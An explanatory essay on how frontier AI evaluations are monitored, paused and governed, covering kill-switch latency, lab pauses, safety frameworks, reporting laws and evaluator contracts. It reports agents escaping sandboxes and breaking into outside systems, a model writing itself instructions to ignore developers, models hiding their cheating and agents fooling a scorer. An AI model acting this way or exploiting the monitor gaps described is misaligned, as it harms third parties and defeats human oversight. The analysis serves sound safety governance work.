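凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, describes how Control Room stops one of OpenAI's research jobs. The monitoring system sends Control Room the job's identification number. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and rejects the request if Control Room has marked the job as terminated. Without new output, the agent cannot choose another action.

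The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache in the permission check, which presumably lets a stopped job briefly use an old approval. OpenAI is trying to remove the delay.

Control Room also fails closed. If it breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the connected jobs get no more output until it works again. This is a sensible precaution against agents that have already taken over other internal servers, but it means one fault can halt a great deal of research. If Control Room worked 99.9% of the time, its outages would stop every connected job for almost nine hours a year.

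Failing closed does not help if the monitor misses the problem or never sends the order to stop. Cutting off the model may not end a program that the agent has already started, so someone may also have to shut down the sandbox. Stopping the evaluation can't undo what has already happened outside the sandbox. If Control Room had halted Mythos 5 just after it published its package on PyPI, other systems could still have installed the package.

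According to 凤凰网, OpenAI's customer-facing services have a more centralised design and already have ways to take a model offline in an emergency. Giving evaluations the same controls as deployment therefore means adding a way to do this, which should not affect the score of a run that stays in scope. OpenAI says that Control Room connects every research workload that uses a model, but 凤凰网 reports that all frontier jobs are connected and others are still to come.

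### What an agent can do before it stops

The table assumes that an agent takes one action every ten seconds. The last column shows the total number of actions if 1,200 agents, roughly the number that found OpenAI's second message board, all worked at once.

| Time until the stop | Actions by one agent | Actions by 1,200 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 35 seconds | 3 | 3,600 |
| 30 minutes | 180 | 216,000 |
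| 1 hour | 360 | 432,000 |
| 1 week | 60,480 | About 73 million |

A week's delay is realistic if an evaluator only reviews finished transcripts. OpenAI's agents kept going for a week, from the alert on 27 June to the server crash on 4 July.

The delays in a stop rule add up. OpenAI's target is to send an alert within 30 minutes, and staff then have another 30 minutes to assess it. One agent could take 360 actions in that hour, and Control Room's 35 seconds would add only about three more. Making Control Room instant would therefore prevent very few actions, whereas letting a monitor order the stop without waiting for staff could prevent 180. OpenAI eventually wants shutdown to be fully automatic for severe problems.

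Even a three-action delay can be too long for a high-stakes action like uploading the PyPI package, so evaluators also need a control that blocks such actions before they happen.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI applied a weak test when it restarted cyber evaluations in early July. The evaluations resumed once responders had repaired the package server, although nobody had established what the agents' message board meant or why the agents had attacked the server. Agents were back on the internet within about a day.

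OpenAI set a more demanding test for the long-running model that had published its speedrun result against instructions. The company restored limited staff access only after building new evaluations and safeguards based on the model's failures, so it had some reason to think those failures would not recur.

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that might reach the internet. Then, on 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its upcoming Astra model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's safety framework required the company to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. This was a stop condition in the strict sense, because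 OpenAI had committed to it in advance. The company also acted on the possibility of a critical capability, without waiting for proof.

On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, calls this the first time the company had paused parts of AI development over safety concerns. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, as did other research and product work. When OpenAI resumed the tool-using workloads it had stopped, it started with restricted code execution and then gave priority to safety and alignment work. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until smaller runs had provided more evidence that its safeguards worked and its models behaved well.

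OpenAI has not given a figure for the cost. Experts told Forlini that the computing power used to investigate the breach probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That estimate excludes staff time and the cost of delayed training.

A research model triggered OpenAI's next pause, from 20 September to 1 October, by getting past the network restrictions in its training environment and contacting an outside chatbot while working on a research question. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it manually. An agent acting every ten seconds would have taken 900 more actions in that time.

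If this was a top-priority alert, staff also missed the 30-minute limit by about two hours. TechSpot doesn't explain why. The person who acknowledged the alert may have assumed the automatic shutdown had worked. An automatic stop should therefore report whether the run has ended, and a person should check. Control Room's fail-closed design would prevent a similar failure only if the fault was in the stopping system, not in the link between the monitor and that system.

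This pause covered training, evaluations and any use of OpenAI's most capable models with tools, so it was much broader than the two-week pause in reinforcement learning. OpenAI would restart only after validating its fixes and doing further adversarial testing. It also decided not to resume training the model that had escaped, and planned a new run with more alignment work. OpenAI therefore lost 11 days of frontier work and probably much of the computing power it had already used on that model.

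### Anthropic's pauses

In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month because its staff could no longer check new environments as fast as they were being built. This was its first large stop of the year, and it came before Anthropic knew of any incident. Faulty environments had to be fixed and pass a new review before Anthropic would use them in another training run.

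After finding its incidents in July, Anthropic suspended outside cyber evaluations of its pre-release models and briefly suspended its own. Both had resumed by 31 August. Its own evaluations resumed with the new classifier and stronger isolation for high-risk sandboxes, and the outside evaluations resumed with the practices Anthropic had asked partners to adopt. Anthropic also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Most training had resumed by the end of August, but some environments were waiting for a manual review and others for a better version of the classifier. Anthropic does not say what these pauses cost.

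Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (19 August 2026) reported Anthropic's position that its safeguards prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some of its own training for several weeks. That pause had probably begun by the time the article appeared, so the two companies' responses were more alike than the article suggested.

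### False alarms in long runs

A common objection to strict stop rules is that false alarms would make long evaluations almost impossible to finish. If false alarms occur at random, λ times an hour on average, the chance that a run of T hours has none is

e^(−λT)

With an average of one false alarm per 100 hours, a 10-hour run has a 90% chance of finishing without one. A 34-hour run, as long as the longest in Anthropic's incidents, has a 71% chance, and a week-long run has only a 19% chance. If every alarm ended the run, false alarms would stop about four in five week-long runs.

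A stop rule can pause a run without ending it. A week-long run would have 1.7 false alarms on average, which would delay it by about 50 minutes if each pause lasted 30 minutes. The evaluator has to save the state of the agent and its environment, and pause the targets too. Otherwise a practice machine might shut down on schedule while the agent is waiting and make the task impossible.

Stopping an evaluation can be worthwhile even if the run is lost. Suppose stopping wastes $1,000 of computing but would prevent a breach as expensive to investigate as the one at Hugging Face, for which the low estimate is $4 million. Stopping then saves money on average if the chance that the alarm marks the start of such a breach is above 1 in 4,000. Counting the harm to the victim would justify stopping at even lower odds. Most alarms in a cyber exercise are much less worrying, however, and staff could not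 pause for every suspicious command. A reasonable rule would be to stop a run immediately for a clear boundary violation, such as unexpected internet access, and to send weaker signals to a second reviewer while the agent continues.

### Delayed knowledge of what a model can do

Halting evaluations also delays the discovery of dangerous capabilities. OpenAI learned about Astra's cyber abilities from internal evaluations in early August, when many of its other workloads were paused. If it had stopped every evaluation after the Hugging Face breach, it would have learned about them later and might have kept using Astra internally under weaker security.

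A delay in evaluation is most dangerous when training continues, because the model can become more capable while nobody is measuring it. OpenAI avoided this in September by stopping training and evaluation together. But stopping both makes it harder to gather the evidence needed for a restart. In August, the company needed evaluations of smaller training runs to decide whether its largest run could go ahead.

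Evaluators can reduce the loss by stopping only the tests that share the suspected fault. A biology question set without tools can continue while a cyber range is offline, and so can an agent evaluation in a separate sandbox that someone has checked. If a developer suspends outside testing for a month, it has to postpone the release too, or the evaluators will have a month less to find dangerous capabilities before customers get the model.

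## What safety frameworks, laws and contracts with evaluators require

OpenAI and Anthropic adopted most of their new evaluation controls after something went wrong, and either company could drop them. Frameworks, laws and contracts are harder to abandon quietly, but most of them deal with a model's release or with catastrophic harm, not with incidents such as an agent breaking into somebody's database during a test.

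### What the companies' frameworks cover

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels of capability, High and Critical. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while Critical capability could open new ones. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. The company's Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards and can recommend more evaluation or stronger protection, but OpenAI's leaders make the final decision.

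OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High, not Critical. The model therefore needed safeguards before release, but the rule about safeguards during development did not apply, even while the model was attacking targets in ExploitGym.

The second document is OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and European law. It covers models that OpenAI has deployed externally and "in some cases internally", where the risk is that a model gets around oversight. OpenAI never meant to release the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, so the framework covered that model only if an evaluation counts as internal deployment. OpenAI does not define that term in the framework.

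OpenAI (2026) published its framework on 28 May, two days after agents in training had reached the internet through the company's package server. The framework has little on how to run an evaluation safely. OpenAI states that models run in sandboxes with restricted outgoing connections by default. It lists this under protection from insider threats, which makes sense if the model itself could be such a threat. The section on incidents describes how staff detect, investigate and report them, but gives no rule for when to stop a run.

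Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. The current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026 and was the third in ten weeks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers evaluations more directly than OpenAI's governance framework does. It has sections on sandboxing and offline monitoring in both training and evaluations, and it describes a review before internal deployment. But its main argument about misaligned models concerns catastrophic harm, which it divides into harm from internal use and from external use. The sections on evaluations are in an appendix about monitoring internal use.

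Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "alert thresholds" meant to give warning before a model becomes dangerous. When a model reaches one, senior governance bodies review and approve a response plan, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition*, a comparison of three companies. In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models that reach its thresholds for automating AI research.

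METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts nine policies with thresholds of some kind, including those of Meta, Microsoft and xAI. An earlier edition covered three policies and found that all three set conditions for halting development and called for evaluations that draw out a model's full capabilities. Developers had therefore committed to the kind of test that went wrong in 2026.

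The detailed rules for evaluation runs are mostly in newer documents, as the table shows.

| Document | When it applies | Isolation and monitoring | Stopping | Outside evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's governance framework, May 2026 | Models released externally; some internal use | Sandboxes by default; nothing specific to evaluations | No rule for evaluation runs | OpenAI "may" seek their input |
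| OpenAI's research requirements, August 2026 | Training and evaluations with tools, for models at Sol's level or above | Both required | Pause unless staff disprove a top-priority alert | No rules for them |
| OpenAI's training guidelines, September 2026 | Before a frontier reinforcement learning run starts or continues | Both required for training; permanent records of evaluations | Automatic pause if nobody answers a priority alert | Auditors can check the safety argument |
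| Anthropic's partner practices, August 2026 | Cyber evaluations with reduced safeguards | Both required | Monitor ends a run that leaves its scope | The practices apply to them |

A company can change a blog post or a set of partner practices more easily than a framework it has filed to meet a legal duty. OpenAI said in August that it would revise the Preparedness Framework to bring its new safeguards together across training and deployment, which could make these rules harder to change.

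### The ordering problem

A threshold can trigger safeguards only after someone has found that a model crossed it, usually through an evaluation. The first evaluation of a newly dangerous model may therefore run under safeguards chosen for a weaker model.

Suppose a developer requires a hardened sandbox for any model that scores 50 or more on a cyber test. The last version scored 40, so the developer tests the new version in an ordinary sandbox. The new version scores 58, which means it needed the hardened sandbox, but by then it has already completed thousands of runs in the ordinary one.

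The usual answer is a safety margin. Let s be the model's last score, g the most it could have gained since then, and e the amount by which the last test may have underestimated it. If T is the threshold, the developer should apply the stricter safeguards to the next evaluation whenever

s + g + e ≥ T

If a model last scored 40, may have gained 15 points and may have been underestimated by 5, its score could be as high as 60, so the next test should run in the hardened sandbox. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds are similarly meant to flag a model that might reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests.

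The weak point is g, because a developer's estimate from earlier models fails when a new model improves by more than any before it, which is when the margin matters most. A larger margin puts strict safeguards on many models that turn out not to need them. METR notes that xAI relies heavily on quantitative benchmarks. A benchmark gives a clear trigger, but the developer has no score until the test has run, so a margin is especially important in frameworks that rely on benchmarks.

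The problem is much smaller for a biology question set without tools, because the developer can restrict access to the unfiltered model and its answers until the evaluation is scored. But an agent with a network connection can cause harm before then.

### Does the Critical level solve it?

OpenAI's Critical level deals with part of the problem because it applies during development. OpenAI says in its governance framework that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, which makes the level more useful than if the company waited for proof. It did so with its Astra model on 7 August 2026.

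Astra still shows the ordering problem in practice. OpenAI extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools only after the finding. Until then, staff could give the model tools for ordinary work without that extra monitoring. The evaluations behind the finding were probably better protected than they would have been in June, because OpenAI had tightened its research environments in response to the Hugging Face breach. Without the breach, the company might well have discovered Astra's abilities in an environment like the one its earlier agents had escaped.

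A bigger difficulty is that the threshold is very high. In OpenAI's governance framework, the top tier for cyber offence covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the April 2025 version, says the Critical cyber threshold "sounds extremely high". The models at Irregular broke into real companies with far less ability than that.

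Thresholds like these are designed for severe harm. OpenAI's governance framework concerns foreseeable risks such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. Such thresholds are sensible for deciding how well to protect a model with millions of users, but an evaluator also has to protect a small company whose name happens to match a fictional target. A model can harm that company long before it is capable of causing $1 billion of damage.

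Another complaint in the same critique is that the framework doesn't specify how much assurance the safeguards must provide, and so "isn't much of a commitment". For an evaluation, specifying this would mean setting how often an agent may get out of the sandbox in testing before the sandbox counts as inadequate. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, so a committee has to decide in each case what is sufficient.

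OpenAI's August requirements avoid the ordering problem more successfully because their triggers are known before the test. The strictest security rules cover all work with Astra and every cyber-related workload, whichever model is running. OpenAI can tell that a task is a cyberattack without first measuring the model. The monitoring rule applies to any model at least as capable as Sol. A new model has no rating until somebody tests it, so this rule works only if OpenAI assumes that the successor to a Sol-level model is also at Sol's level, an assumption that is easy to make and rarely wrong.

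### A safety case before the run

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power have long used them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes them in terms of deployment, which is also how developers have usually thought about safety. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also covers development, which it defines as designing, training, fine-tuning and applying safeguards. A capability evaluation is not clearly any of these activities. Giving the model to an outside evaluator might count as deployment, since the paper's definition of deployment includes release to certain users.

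In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation.

The guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, the process has several internal checks:

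- A team member who did not write the safety case writes a dissenting report, looking for holes in the argument and giving a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
- Senior leaders then review the case. They include a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
- The leaders responsible for the run answer for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and this counts in their performance reviews.
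- If a new problem might invalidate the argument, such as a newly discovered security flaw, a prepared plan for pausing all the affected training takes effect immediately.

The vetoes are a real change from the Preparedness Framework, under which the Safety Advisory Group advises and OpenAI's leaders decide. But the reviewers are still OpenAI executives, who have an interest in finishing the run.

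The last rule would have been the most useful in July, but the guidelines apply to training and the July runs were evaluations. When responders found that agents had taken over the package server, any argument that relied on that server for containment was no longer valid. If the guidelines had applied, staff would have had to pause the affected runs until they had a new argument, even if they had repaired the server. The guidelines cover evaluations mainly through record-keeping, since OpenAI wants to keep tamper-proof logs of agents' interactions in training, evaluations and internal deployment.

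Extending the guidelines to evaluations would be simple in principle, but it raises the ordering problem again. A developer can argue that a model is safe to test because it cannot do serious harm, because it will not try, or because the controls would stop it. The first argument depends on the capability evaluation that has not happened yet. The second depends on alignment tests, which missed the behaviour of several models in 2026. Only the third can be made before the capability evaluation without assuming its result. The developer still has to test the controls, for example against the strongest existing model or in a short, closely supervised trial of the new one.

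So a safety case can solve the ordering problem if it relies on containment and monitoring, and if the developer starts small. OpenAI took roughly this approach to its largest planned training run in August. A case that relies on the model's supposed weakness would leave the problem unsolved.

By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moves from research to staff use and again before release. OpenAI says it relies on sandboxes during research, on alignment tests and close monitoring during staff use, and on protection against misuse and misalignment after release. Most capability evaluations of a new model happen during research, before the first review, so their safety depends more on the sandbox than on what the reviews might find.

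### Would an incident during testing be reportable?

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, took effect in January 2026. A developer has 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert the authorities within 24 hours.

Most of the 2026 incidents would probably not qualify, because the definition is narrow. It covers deaths or injuries caused by loss of control of a model or by unauthorised access to its weights, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. Nobody died or was injured in the known incidents, and the damage was far below the law's threshold for catastrophe, which is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage.

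The remaining category, which is harder to apply, covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The law excludes deception that an evaluation was designed to bring out. ExploitGym tests hacking, so that exclusion would not obviously cover agents that tried to fool the scoring system. But METR saw no sign that the agents were trying to deceive people, and a scoring system may not count as a control. In AISI's test, the agent deceived strangers rather than its developer.

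Some less dramatic incidents come closer to the definition than a break-in at a real company does, even though they hurt nobody outside OpenAI. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that an unreleased model in the Astra family wrote instructions into its own summaries telling itself to ignore developer messages. OpenAI found 27 affected summaries. In another case, models left instructions for their future selves on how to hide their cheating. These incidents would still fall under this reporting category only if OpenAI concluded that they showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

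Under SB 53, too, giving a model to a third party mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment. The duties attached to deployment, such as publishing a transparency report, therefore do not start when Irregular or AISI gets access. However, large developers must regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. After amendments, its definitions closely follow California's, so this deadline probably won't apply to the incidents that California's law leaves out.

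The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI fits these incidents best. Developers can sign the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and its safety and security chapter sets deadlines for initial incident reports according to the type of harm. A signatory has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model. The break-in at Hugging Face, where agents gained administrator access to production systems, could reasonably count as one. The other deadlines range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health or property.

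It is less clear whether this applies to an unreleased model. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials. OpenAI did not plan to test its agents on Hugging Face, so it could argue that its research model was exempt, though a regulator could answer that Sol also took part and that the victim's systems were real.

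| Rule | Deadline | Would it cover the Hugging Face breach? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Probably not |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | Probably not |
| EU Code of Practice | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | Plausibly, with doubt about unreleased models |
| OpenAI's voluntary process, September 2026 | 6 or 12 business days; longer for complex cases | Yes, probably on the slowest track |

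The last row describes a process that OpenAI introduced for disclosing cases. Its alignment researcher Kai Chen told Fried and Sabin that OpenAI did so because the industry has no shared framework with explicit disclosure standards. Any employee can flag a suspected case. Cases that are ready for disclosure become public within six business days, and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Larger investigations take longer and generally involve third parties, so the public may wait longest for cases in which an agent has harmed somebody. However, OpenAI can publish an initial notice earlier, and its September training guidelines reportedly call for telling affected third parties as soon as possible.

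This process covers far more than the laws do, including minor incidents and cases whose significance is uncertain. OpenAI decides what to disclose. Employees who disagree with a decision not to disclose can appeal to senior leaders, but not to anyone outside the company.

Reporting deadlines would have made little difference in the summer of 2026, because the companies disclosed the incidents soon after learning of them. OpenAI went public a day after connecting its agents to the breach, and Anthropic within about a week of finding its first incidents. The long delay came before anyone noticed the attacks by Anthropic's models. Under California law and OpenAI's process, the reporting period starts only when somebody notices an incident, so a developer that monitors poorly can miss an attack for months and still report it on time.

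OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* contains a possible example. It describes the behaviour in the first six reports as observed in the previous six months, but Fried and Sabin date the earliest incident to October, about 11 months before publication. Both can be true if OpenAI noticed that incident long after it happened.

### Duties that developers pass to evaluators

Contracts and terms of access can fill some of the gaps, because they can cover a specific test and don't depend on a catastrophic-risk threshold. Anthropic asked outside testers to commit to its August practices, but such a request can be hard to refuse when the developer controls access to an unreleased model.

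The practices apply in full when a partner uses its own harness, sandbox or agents for cyber-related evaluations. Customers who use models with safeguards, such as Claude Fable 5, are exempt. Anthropic is preparing companion practices for partners who have Claude Mythos 5, which runs without cyber safeguards even outside evaluations. This extension is sensible because a security firm using Mythos 5 for defensive work could make the same network mistake as an evaluator.

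The August practices apply only to cyber tests. Anthropic plans to extend its guidance beyond evaluations, but AI research evaluations are a more obvious gap, since OpenAI's speedrun model caused trouble without being given a cyber task.

The review of third-party testing that OpenAI promised in August would also cover how evaluators handle credentials and how each side notifies the other about incidents. Notification needs attention because AISI took six days after stopping its runs to tell OpenAI that Sol was involved. Under a law like New York's, the 72-hour reporting period would not begin until the developer heard about the incident. A contract could require the evaluator to give notice within a day, even if it does not yet know whose model was responsible.

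OpenAI also planned to bring together national AI institutes, independent evaluators and other developers to work on shared practices, and to take part in Irregular's white paper on containment. Common rules would help evaluators, which often test models for several developers. If one client requires a sealed network and another wants live internet access, the evaluator has to maintain two set-ups, which increases the chance of leaving a connection open by mistake.

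These duties also take time and money to meet. A developer that imposes them without extending the usual few days for a test could drive away smaller evaluators and so get less outside scrutiny.

### Deep access and security

To run a test safely, evaluators need more than the ability to send prompts. Access to the model's reasoning helps with monitoring, and details of the developer's systems help evaluators judge whether a sandbox will contain the model. But anyone with this information could leak it or have it stolen.

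OpenAI's governance framework shows how protecting unreleased models conflicts with evaluating them. To protect these models, OpenAI restricts access to authorised staff, limits the rate of requests, and monitors use. An outside evaluation requires people from another organisation to make a very large number of requests to an unreleased model with some safeguards removed, so each of these restrictions, though reasonable, makes the evaluation harder.

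| Where the test runs | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator's systems, through the developer's API | The evaluator can keep its tasks private | The developer cannot easily check the network |
| Developer's systems | The developer can check isolation and read the model's activations | Outsiders enter sensitive systems, and the developer may see the tasks |
| Evaluator's systems, with a copy of the weights | The evaluator can cut every outside connection | A thief has another place to steal the weights |

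For the most dangerous cyber tests, the developer's systems are probably the safest of these options. But the developer could then see the tasks and train on them, even by accident. An evaluator can reduce that risk by holding back some tasks for a separate test that needs less protection.

Rules about what staff may share also cause conflict. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called a breach of trust. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, addressed to the company's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns and work closely with outside experts. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation, and Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said that the three had broken its policies on sensitive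 information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The public record does not show who was right, but either way the dispute is a good argument for the "well-defined internal procedures" that Korbak and colleagues ask for. If employees have to guess what they may tell an outside evaluator, cautious ones will share too little for the evaluator to do its job, and others may reveal something that helps an attacker.

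### Who answers for a shared environment

Responsibility was split in the incidents at Irregular, which ran the environment while Anthropic supplied the model and its prompts. Either company could have found the open connection by checking.

Anthropic wrote in August that its "internal security posture was not a contributing factor", because the models had an open connection and did not break out of anything. But in the same post it attributed the incidents partly to a failure of operational security. The first statement is accurate if internal security means the security of Anthropic's own systems. However, Anthropic, not Irregular, decided to let a model with reduced safeguards run in an environment whose network Anthropic had not verified.

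The August practices assign partners most of the daily work of preventing a repeat, including verifying the sandbox and running the monitor. They set no penalty for a partner that fails to do this work, and they don't specify who would compensate a victim. The state laws don't resolve either issue, because their reporting requirements apply to developers, who must report to the state.

A workable division would make each side responsible for the controls it operates, and the developer also responsible for the decision to hand over the model. An evaluator that leaves a port open after promising to seal it is at fault, but the developer shares the fault if it never asked for proof that the network was sealed. Victims should be able to seek compensation from the developer first, since they cannot know which contract covered the test. The developer can then recover money from an evaluator that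 broke its commitments.

The objection to this is that an evaluator with little to lose may be careless. But unlimited liability would be worse for a small evaluator. Investigating the Hugging Face breach alone probably used millions of dollars of computing power, and a nonprofit facing a bill of that size might stop running cyber tests. Insurance or a cap on liability could give evaluators some incentive to be careful without bankrupting them.

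When clients share an environment, contracts should also let the evaluator tell all of them about a dangerous fault immediately, without naming the developer whose model exposed it. Irregular used the same environment for several developers, so a fault that one of them found put the others at risk too. Irregular warned OpenAI fairly quickly, but the warning depended on goodwill, and a confidentiality clause could have delayed it.
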